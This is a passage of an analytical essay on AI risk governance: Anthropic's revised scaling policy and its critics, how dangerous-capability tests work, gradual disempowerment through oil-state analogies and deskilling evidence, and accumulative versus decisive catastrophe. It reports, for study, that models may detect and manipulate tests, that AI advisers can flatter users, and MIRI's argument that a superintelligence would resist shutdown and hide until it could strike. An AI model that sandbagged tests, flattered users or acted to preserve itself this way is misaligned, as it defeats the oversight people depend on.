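Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, doesn't think the prisoner's dilemma describes the industry at all. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that some companies not far behind the leaders, which he declined to name, would see another's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. That fits the table above, where B gets its best result by continuing while A pauses. His claim goes further if such a company would also rather race than have everyone pause, because B's 2 and 3 in the table would then change places. B would continue even if A offered to pause with it, and only a law or some other outside pressure could stop it.

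The table also leaves out everyone who doesn't work for A or B. Anthropic's own argument is about them, because it claims that if careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Some invented figures show what this requires. Say that B has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it continues, and that A, which is more careful, has a 2% chance. If A pauses, the risk is 10%. If A continues and has no effect on B, the risk is

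1 − (0.98 × 0.90) = 0.118

or 11.8%. For A to make the world safer by continuing, its presence has to cut B's risk from 10% to below about 8.2%. It might do this by publishing safety methods that B adopts, or by persuading a government to regulate both. If A is as dangerous as B, it could only break even, and only by cutting B's risk to zero.

Competition from A could also make B hurry, which would raise B's risk. The case for continuing therefore depends on how safe the careful company really is and how much it influences the others. Anthropic makes this argument but doesn't estimate either quantity in the policy. It promises that if it goes ahead partly because rivals are dangerous too, it will publish its comparison with them and report what it has done to push for regulation.

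### The companies' reasons and the critics' reply

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the danger thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Second, governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth, and discussion of safety had made little progress in Washington. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the next levels. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

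An executive put it more bluntly to TIME. According to Semafor, the executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Karnofsky adds a reason from inside Anthropic. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have been extremely damaging to it. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he thinks people will report risks more honestly when an alarming finding no longer commits the company to stop.

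He is probably right about the pressure, and his admission is more credible because it reflects badly on his own side's past conduct. His remedy is more debatable. Anthropic removed the penalty and kept control of the assessment, when it could have left the penalty in place and given the assessment to somebody with nothing to lose from a pause. Anthropic answers that no well-established organisation does this work yet. Williams and Freund accept that this may be true, but reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to use them.

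Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within about two years, which means the company withdrew the promise shortly before it might have had to keep it. He defends the timing by arguing that a last-minute change would have sent a much worse signal and that the old targets were already distorting the company's work. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but he accepts that the company was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself.

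Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. A company that stopped work because of its own findings would attract attention from the public and regulators, whereas one that published an alarming report and carried on would attract much less. They also feared that other companies, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would weaken their own without adding anything in return.

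They came round on practical grounds, since they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the footnote to escape it, or drop the promise and explain why, and they preferred the last. This is a reasonable judgement about honesty, but it is little help in judging safety, because it assumes that the promise would have failed.

Chris Painter, a director of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, welcomed the published reports and goals. But he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Without a firm limit, people have no clear moment at which to object. Each small step can look acceptable compared with the last, and the company may end up doing something it would once have refused to do.

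The companies' main argument is that no company can stop alone. By the critics' logic, the remedy is then a rule for all of them. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested this. In early 2026 Williams and Freund judged that Anthropic was doing less to win such rules than its own reasoning required, though they recognised that the political climate made this hard.

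### How the tests are supposed to work

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks that shows whether a model could help someone do serious harm. OpenAI, for example, tests whether a model can give useful advice at each of five stages of making and releasing a biological weapon, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. It starts with automated tests and can follow them with slower work by human experts. A company also has to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because refusals hide what the model can do.

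Anthropic's 2023 policy specified when the company would test its models for dangerous capabilities. Models generally become more capable as developers use more computing power to train them, so Anthropic planned to test whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold, and also every three months. It aimed to design tests that would give warning at about a sixth of the computing power at which a model would become dangerous.

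Suppose the danger begins at 600 units, so the alarm should go off at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 99 units and doesn't test again until 396. The second test sets off the alarm while the model is still well short of 600. The plan is sound as long as the gap between tests is smaller than the margin of safety and someone knows the level at which the danger begins.

Anthropic (2026) records on its page of policy updates that, after a year under its safety policy, it found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they might have underestimated its abilities. One round of tests was three days late. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, and lengthened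 the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushing them.

The late tests are trivial, and a company that publishes a three-day lapse is hardly hiding much. The missing margin is more serious because the whole plan depended on it. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and asked its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This was more flexible and gave more weight to the judgement of the company's own employees.

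### When the answers stopped being clear

By early 2026, quick tests of biological knowledge couldn't settle how risky Anthropic's models were. The models passed most of the tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing didn't show that the risk was high either, because a person who can answer questions about a germ may still be unable to grow one. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

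In this case the policy did protect the public. Anthropic turned on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out the danger. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Karnofsky credits the policy with getting busy teams across the company to cooperate on the safeguards, and doubts the teams would otherwise have made the models as resistant to misuse. He is less sure that this was the best use of their effort.

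A second case is harder to interpret. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to show how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not meet this threshold. It added that ruling out that a model had met it was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, a doubling of the speed of AI progress.

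Anthropic dropped the old threshold just as it was running out of ways to show that its models were below it. An outsider can't tell whether that was the reason or whether the threshold was badly drawn. To its credit, the company still acted despite the uncertainty. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 along with the announcement, and version 3.0 requires reports on all its public models every three to six months. Those reports also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risks. Williams and Freund knew of no other leading developer that explained its decisions in this structured way.

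Tests could become less reliable as models become more capable. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a future model might notice it was being tested and conceal what it could do. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can always rule out sabotage, partly because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests. OpenAI treats every result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since someone may later find a way to get more out of the same model. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

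Commercial pressure can also cut the time for testing. When OpenAI published its 2025 framework, The Decoder noted recent reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023.

### Harms that the tests leave out

The companies test for disasters that happen quickly. OpenAI's framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 OpenAI used these criteria to remove persuasion from the framework. It handles persuasion through other rules, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and argues that much of the problem needs a society-wide response.

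This choice has some merit. Fortune cites research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories, so a persuasive model isn't necessarily harmful. It would also be hard to measure in a laboratory what millions of such conversations do to public debate over several years. But under the criteria, a harm can be excluded from the most demanding checks because it is slow. Anthropic made a similar choice in 2023, when it limited its policy to damage that a model causes directly and left out "broader societal processes". The rules on what a company must look for now include the event-focus that Liu and colleagues criticised.

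Version 3.0 also narrows the list by dropping radiological and nuclear weapons, along with a reference to cyber operations, which the old policy had treated as a capability under active assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy and guessed that Anthropic now considers these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe.

### Which protections are binding

By 2026 California, New York and the European Union had adopted rules that require, or will require, leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic counts this as a success of its policy, since the early voluntary frameworks helped shape the rules. Most of the companies' commitments go beyond what the rules require.

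| Protection | What holds the company to it |
|---|---|
| Publishing a framework for catastrophic risks | Law |
| Keeping Anthropic's level 3 safeguards | Its own policy |
| Delaying a model when Anthropic is clearly ahead | Its own policy, and its own view of whether it is ahead |
| Staying safer than a careless rival | OpenAI's own policy |
| Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports | Its own policy, with a say for the Trust |

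OpenAI and Anthropic both set out their legal duties in documents separate from their voluntary safety policies. OpenAI publishes a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European requirements, and describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework. The separation makes it easier to see what the law requires, but it also lets a company rewrite its voluntary policy without changing the document it wrote for regulators.

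Outside review could make the voluntary part more reliable, but version 3.0 requires it only when a report covers a model powerful enough to double the speed of AI progress and when the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers would see a nearly complete report and could publish their criticisms. They must not have a financial stake in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. These are better terms than the credit-rating agencies or Boeing's representatives worked under, but the reviewers can't stop a release. In April 2026 Anthropic let the Trust approve the choice of reviewers and request a review in other cases.

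Anthropic has also promised a yearly outside check, which covers whether the company followed its main procedures but not whether its decisions were safe. For most purposes, as Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". Its staff may be a stronger check for now, because much of the workforce can read the complete reports and Anthropic has promised not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

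Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that no law had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions. He had noticed that legislators, worried about slowing the industry down, much prefer to require what companies already do. He concluded that companies should adopt more safeguards that burden them little, which the law can then make compulsory. By the same reasoning, a duty to pause is now harder to enact, because the company that first promised to pause has told legislators that it can't realistically pause alone.

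## Gradual disempowerment: states that no longer depend on their citizens

Anthropic's first safety policy covered damage that an AI model causes directly, but not slower changes in society. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that these changes could be just as permanent, with people losing control of their economies, cultures and governments even if every AI system does what its owner asks. In their view, governments have looked after people largely because they needed them, and AI could end that need.

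### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for how far a system gives people what they want, and they apply it to whole economies and governments as well as to AI. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly serve people's wishes today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep them doing so. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
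3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. This would be an existential catastrophe.

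The second claim matters most. If a town's voters throw out a mayor who let the buses break down, they have used explicit control. But the next mayor also has a reason to fix the buses that doesn't depend on elections. Without buses, nurses and shop workers can't get to work, businesses close and the town loses tax revenue. This is implicit control, and it works even if no passenger complains. Kulveit and colleagues think that it may be the more important kind, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

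In the United States, workers have received about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Firms therefore mostly make things for people who earn their money by working. If AI did most of the work, people would lose most of their wages, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other jobs. AI could eventually do those jobs too. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a company that insists on human checks will be slower than a competitor that skips them. Students and employers will also stop investing in skills that they expect a machine to have soon, which leaves fewer people able to do the work and makes the machine harder to avoid.

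### Taxes, security forces and law

A government that lives on its people's taxes loses money when it harms them. Suppose it gets 90 of every 100 units of revenue from people's wages and spending, and 10 from companies that run AI. A policy that makes people 20% poorer costs it 18 units. If the shares are reversed, the same policy costs it 2. The government may have other reasons to avoid the policy, but it would have little financial reason to.

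Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them for money and soldiers. A state that needs skilled workers and willing troops has a reason to build schools and extend the vote. South Korea and Taiwan invested heavily in education under autocratic governments and became democracies about two generations later.

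A government that relies on police and soldiers can't treat them or their families too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both limits on government power, and a government that could predict a protest might stop it before it began.

Civilians can also refuse to cooperate, as the strikers and officials who defeated the Kapp putsch did in 1920. If software had run Berlin's power stations and ministries, Kapp might not have needed their cooperation, and the outcome would have depended on whose orders the software obeyed. Systems built to obey only the lawful chancellor would have protected the government better than the generals who refused to fight Kapp. But the same systems would have obeyed Hitler when he became chancellor in 1933, as the civil servants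 did.

The law also depends on people to write it, interpret it and decide when to excuse minor breaches, such as a late form. AI already helps to draft contracts and analyse legal documents. If it also drafted statutes and decided cases, the law could become too complicated for a citizen to follow without AI. A court that wanted to check an AI's decision might need a second AI to explain it.

Governments would have good reasons to automate their work. AI could be cheaper and faster than human staff, and a country that refused it could fall behind its rivals. AI officials would also take no bribes and build no power base of their own. But they would not resist an abusive order out of conscience unless somebody designed them to.

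The argument slightly overstates how much being needed protects people. Slave owners in the American South depended entirely on the labour of people they treated brutally. Workers gain power from an employer's need for them only if they can withhold their work. Governments also support many pensioners and disabled people who do no paid work, though these people have votes, and relatives who pay taxes. A more careful claim is that the ability to refuse has been one of people's main sources of power, and that nobody knows how well the other sources would work without it.

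### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people keep their comforts but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they also lose their comforts and possibly their freedom.

| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are richer than before but control a shrinking share of resources | People struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities |
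| Culture | Human art flourishes, but AI makes most of what people read and watch | AI systems manipulate people, or produce a culture that people can't follow |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI advice that voters can't assess | The state treats people as a threat or a source of delay |

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive 60 of them. It then grows to 10,000 units, mostly through AI companies trading with each other, and people receive 300. They have five times as much income, but their share has dropped from 60% to 3%. Their disempowerment is relative as long as prices stay the same. It becomes absolute if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy twentyfold, because 300 units then buy only a quarter as much land and energy as 60 did before.

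"Gradual Disempowerment" compares relative cultural disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists make more elaborate work and reach larger audiences, but their cultures have little influence on the countries around them.

"Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that such a future is not obviously bad in itself, at least for culture. Someone who values comfort more than control might even prefer it. The main danger is that people without influence would have no way to stop a slide from relative to absolute disempowerment. Parliaments and courts would have lost their real power by then, and if the state turned hostile, it could harm people through them.

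People can depend on AI without losing power to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. A city that uses AI to run its water supply depends on AI, but it is still in control if it keeps engineers who could take over.

### How fixing one system can weaken another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy system would correct a failing one. Governments regulate markets and public opinion influences governments, but the links between these systems can also spread harmful influence. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking.

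A remedy can also move the problem somewhere else. If AI put most people out of work, the government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. This would keep people fed, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. A government that controls AI-made news to protect its citizens gains power over what they hear, which Hungary's Media Council showed can be dangerous. Giving voters more direct power helps only if AI hasn't already distorted their opinions.

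*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment starts in culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it claims that social media recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. This claim is too confident. In experiments during the 2020 American election, researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months, and found no significant change in how polarised those users were. Three months may be too short to undo years of use, so the experiments don't rule out an effect.

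### What oil states show

No country has replaced most of its workers with AI, so the best available evidence comes from rentier states. These states get much of their income from abroad, usually by selling oil, so they rely less on taxing their people.

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a "token tax" on AI, also uses this comparison, and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have used oil money to give their citizens a fairly comfortable life while allowing them little say in politics. Those citizens are closer to relative disempowerment than to absolute disempowerment.

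Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated an equation of this form:

democracy score = constant − 0.0346 × oil exports as a percentage of GDP + other factors

The other factors included the country's income, its score five years earlier, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. He measured oil exports five years before the score, to make it more likely that oil was affecting politics than the reverse. Angola's oil exports were worth 45% of its GDP, so its estimated loss is a little over 1.5 points.

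A new oil field also makes a country richer, which tends to help democracy, so the net effect depends on how rich the country already was. Ross worked out what would happen if a country of 20 million people began to export $10 billion of oil a year. Its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points over five years if its average income were $800, but by only 0.16 if its average income were $8,000.

He then tried to find out why oil had this effect. When he added the share of revenue that each government raised from personal and company taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Adding government spending, which can buy loyalty, reduced it by 7%, and adding military spending reduced it by 6%. The tax result supports Kulveit and colleagues, but it leaves most of the effect unexplained. They also expect a gradual erosion, whereas the influence of taxes faded within two or three years.

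Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil states may differ from others in ways that researchers can't measure. A country with a long history of weak institutions might be undemocratic with or without oil. They therefore collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself at different dates, which removes the influence of anything permanent about it. Of the 53 countries they examined that relied on oil or minerals, only 8 tended to be less democratic when resource income was higher. In 19, democracy and resource income rose and fell together, and in 26 there was no clear pattern. They found no resource curse in their statistical tests either. Ross had reported in a footnote that his own result for oil lost its statistical significance when he compared countries only with themselves.

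Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, so the early data show little about oil's effects. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

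Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate, but after 1980 those without oil did so more than twice as often. Haber and Menaldo had seen many oil states become somewhat more democratic and concluded that oil did not harm democracy. Andersen and Ross replied that other countries had democratised much more, so oil may well have kept its producers from doing the same.

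Their explanation is persuasive, but the size of the effect depends heavily on its assumed starting date. A typical difference in oil income lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the effect began in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it began in 1984.

The most important finding for the AI argument is that oil keeps dictatorships in power but, on average, has no effect on established democracies. Norway, for example, exports a great deal of oil and remains a democracy. By 2013, in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross was making the narrower claim that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. The comparison with oil is therefore a good reason to expect that AI revenue would help dictators, but a weak reason to expect that it would turn democracies into dictatorships.

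Kulveit and colleagues could reply that oil replaces only citizens' taxes, since rentier states still need human officials, soldiers and oil workers. Iran's shah had enormous oil revenues, but he fell in 1979 after oil workers went on strike and the army stopped defending him. AI could replace these people too, so its effect could be much stronger than oil's. This reply is reasonable, but it means the worst part of the forecast has no precedent.

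The history of oil also suggests that it matters who gets the profits from AI. If AI companies keep them, governments won't become rentiers, but the companies will gain the power instead. If governments tax the profits heavily, people get a share, but the government comes to resemble an oil state. *Position* recommends passing the tax early, while governments still need their citizens' support. Norway is an encouraging example because it was a stable democracy before it found oil.

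### Expertise, decisions and isolation

The argument so far concerns governments' incentives. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) look at how AI changes the people inside an institution. They argue that AI erodes expertise, "short-circuits" decisions and isolates people from each other. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", by which they mean the rule of law, universities, the free press and civic life. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* that Hartzog and Silbey think most of this damage happens when AI is working as intended.

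In a Lawfare interview, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed how AI can undermine staff expertise by misleading staff when it is inaccurate and giving them less reason to practise when it is accurate. The second problem resembles the FAA's loss of expertise as it delegated more work to Boeing.

Officials can also end up signing decisions they did not really make. Suppose a benefits officer approves whatever an AI recommends, 200 times a day. Her name is on each letter, but she could not explain any of them to an applicant who appealed. She is also unlikely to notice when a rule starts to produce cruel results, or to tell her superiors. Jotwell's sympathetic review quotes Hartzog and Silbey's worry that AI deprives institutions of "a source of moral courage and insight".

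The reviewer finds it hardest to dispute the charge that obliging machines isolate people, since those who get used to them may lose patience with colleagues and neighbours. The evidence is less clear. In a four-week trial in 2025 with nearly 1,000 people, those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

The evidence for loss of skill is better. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies (bowel examinations). They looked only at examinations done without the AI. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4%. Such a fast decline is worrying because these were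 experienced doctors, but it may have other causes. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and the doctors' workload may have changed. Randomised trials have generally found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it, so patients may benefit while the system is working but be worse off than before when it is unavailable.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students learning mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse in an exam where nobody could use it. A second version gave hints instead of answers, and its users did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without a chatbot. Changing the instructions therefore removed most of the harm, which counts against the idea that AI systems must erode expertise.

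The measured benefits in public administration are modest so far. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But people are poor judges of how much time they save. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. A department could still decide that drafting letters faster is worth its staff getting less practice, especially if they spent the saved time on difficult cases.

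Hartzog and Silbey's conclusion goes well beyond this evidence. A doctor who loses some skill in three months is far from a health service that no longer works. Institutions can also protect skills on purpose, as airlines do when they have pilots practise flying by hand. The Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) leaves room for this. Its closing warning, that institutions will dissolve "without rules" to limit the spread of AI, is much milder than a death sentence.

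### Objections and replies

**People could own the AI.** If every citizen had shares in AI companies, they could live on the dividends and keep some control. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that owning capital was not enough to keep the English landed aristocracy in power. The aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position, but entrepreneurs overtook it because fast growth rewards whoever finds the new opportunities. The aristocrats lost their power slowly and many stayed rich, but they could count on human judges and police to protect their property. Citizens who owned shares in AI companies would need the companies' AI to serve shareholders and not just managers. If AI also ran the courts and police, it would have to uphold shareholders' rights against a government that wanted their money.

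The government could tax AI and share the proceeds. This requires AI companies and their systems to obey tax law, but it doesn't require the AI to care about people in general. The harder condition is that the government must keep acting in its citizens' interests after it stops needing them. Any AI that advises ministers or enforces their orders would have to be loyal to the constitution, because an AI loyal only to the minister in office would make a bad minister harder to stop.

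**Loyal AI advisers would warn people.** An adviser that could read every bill and contract would greatly help ordinary citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose "AI delegates" to represent people's interests. But the adviser would have to be aligned with the person it advises. One that served the company selling it could keep quiet about that company's lobbying, and one that served the government could discourage protest.

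Even an honest warning may not prevent disempowerment. An adviser can tell a shop owner that automation is weakening everybody's position, but she will still go out of business if she keeps her staff while her competitors replace theirs. She is in the prisoner's dilemma that the AI companies describe. Advisers could help her negotiate an agreement with her competitors, but somebody would have to enforce it. This is why Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

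**The trend is older than AI.** One objection is that corporations and bureaucracies have been escaping people's control for a long time, and societies have survived. *Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that the trend is old. Its fourth claim is that AI would pursue the bad incentives that exist already, and it cites Leggett (2021), who argues that company law can oblige corporations to harm people if that profits the shareholders. But corporations have always needed staff and customers. The steady share of income that goes to American workers suggests that earlier automation did not remove this need, so its history is a poor guide to a technology that might. The objection does suggest that old remedies, such as unions, competition law and limits on lobbying, could still help while companies depend on people.

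**AI may stop improving first.** *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts generally assume uninterrupted technical progress. That assumption is hard to test in advance. If progress stalled while AI still needed human supervisors, most of the six claims would be much weaker. Partial automation could still cause some of the harm, because a government might need far fewer soldiers and clerks long before it needed none.

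Hungarian voters responded in 2026 after years of high inflation and failing public services, but relative disempowerment would come without those warnings, because incomes might be rising and services improving. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which governments keep rushing to help industries in visible trouble but don't address people's slow loss of economic influence. Elections continue, and representatives approve what algorithms recommend. The scenario is fictional and isn't evidence that voters would be so passive, but slow decline is harder to notice than a visible emergency. Voters who noticed early could act through human officials without needing aligned AI, but if they noticed late, they would need the AI in the ministries and security forces to accept the result of an election.

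### Attempts to measure it

People are more likely to notice gradual disempowerment in time if someone measures it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. They would also track how much popular content comes mainly from AI and how complex laws have become. Some of these measures are easier to collect than to interpret. Laws were getting longer before AI, so an increase in their complexity may have other causes, and a company whose directors always follow an AI's advice could truthfully report that people make all its decisions.

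*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human influence as a number between 0 (none) and 1 (strong). The number is a shorthand for thinking about the problem, and it doesn't show how that influence is divided among people. A country where ten executives direct all the AI might score well even if everyone else had lost their influence.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines a narrower risk, that an AI might give users a false picture of reality or lead them to judgements or actions that do not reflect their own values. It used an automated method to look for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters, and the rate rose over time. Users also rated the riskier conversations more highly than others. This weakens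 the hope that loyal advisers will warn people, because a company that trains its AI to please users may produce a flatterer.

The researchers connect this to the larger argument through its effect on work. Before AI replaces people outright, people who use AI will compete with people who don't. If the AI users are more productive but their work no longer reflects their own values, competition will spread that kind of work through the economy. The conversations don't show whether this is happening, because they record what people asked, not what later happened to their jobs or votes.

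*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that small losses of human control over military AI could go undetected until people had already given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, which the field lacks even for military systems alone, and suggests following the same systems over several years to detect the change. Public finances may be easier to start with, because governments already publish the share of their revenue that comes from taxes on wages. If AI lowers that share in some countries well before others, researchers could repeat Ross's comparison and see whether those governments become less responsive to their voters.

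## Accumulated damage compared with sudden AI takeover

People could lose their influence over governments and economies without any disaster, but slow damage could also end in one. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms from AI wear down a society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Her decisive hypothesis is that an artificial superintelligence (an AI that far surpasses people at almost everything) causes an existential catastrophe in one abrupt event.

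| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | One superintelligent AI | Many less powerful AI systems, each doing local damage |
| How it spreads | The AI can reach almost every part of society | Damage passes between particular sectors, for example from markets to politics |
| Why nobody stops it | Each gain in resources makes the AI harder to resist | Earlier damage has used up the capacity to recover |
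| Final step | The AI's own actions | A trigger, which may come from outside |

Researchers who study existential risk have mostly treated it as separate from harms such as biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak openly about the dangers of AI, told CNN that his concerns differed from those of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, enough of the harms that concern Gebru could together cause an existential catastrophe.

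### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment that takes place in 2040. AI assistants run homes, offices and much of city life, and even mirrors and refrigerators are online. Five groups of problems have been growing for years:

- Manipulation: AI systems tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it as that person responds. Fakes are so common that rational public debate has become nearly impossible.
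- Insecurity: Criminals hijack household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to design deadlier germs. People can't tell whether a message from a friend is real.
- Surveillance and loss of trust: Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people begin to censor themselves.
- Economic instability: Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into a bloc led by the United States and another centred on China.
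- Violations of rights: AI systems single people out for unfair scrutiny, often without explanation.

In one scenario of accumulated damage, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, which AI trading had already made unstable, crash, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to cooperate in restoring order. AI systems in hospitals and communications make more mistakes as conditions change. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and the world may never recover.

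The scenario shows well how one failure can make the next one worse, but its trigger is less well chosen. According to the hypothesis, a modest disturbance should be enough to bring down a fragile society. A simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be one of the worst disasters in history even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier damage contributed. A better test would have been a blackout like the one in 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in North America, most of whom had power again within two days. If a blackout of that size could bring down the world of 2040, the years of erosion would clearly be to blame.

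### Why a superintelligence might attack without warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for a sudden end in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which makes much of the same argument in *The Problem*.

MIRI argues that an AI needs to be persistent to complete long and difficult projects. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program that has no desires or emotions, but can't be persuaded to play gently and finds another way to win if a plan fails. An AI that pursued a real-world project in the same way would treat people who interfered as obstacles. Whatever its goal, being switched off or retrained would make it less likely to succeed, while more money, computers and influence would make it more likely to. MIRI also argues that developers can't reliably choose an AI's goals, because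 training shapes what a system does without showing what goal the system is pursuing. A superintelligence would therefore probably want something that people don't, and would compete with them for resources.

The argument for expecting a sudden attack is that if an AI rebelled and failed, its developers would shut it down and watch its successors more closely. An AI that foresaw this would behave well until it was almost certain to win. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* predicts that such an AI would make itself "indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively".

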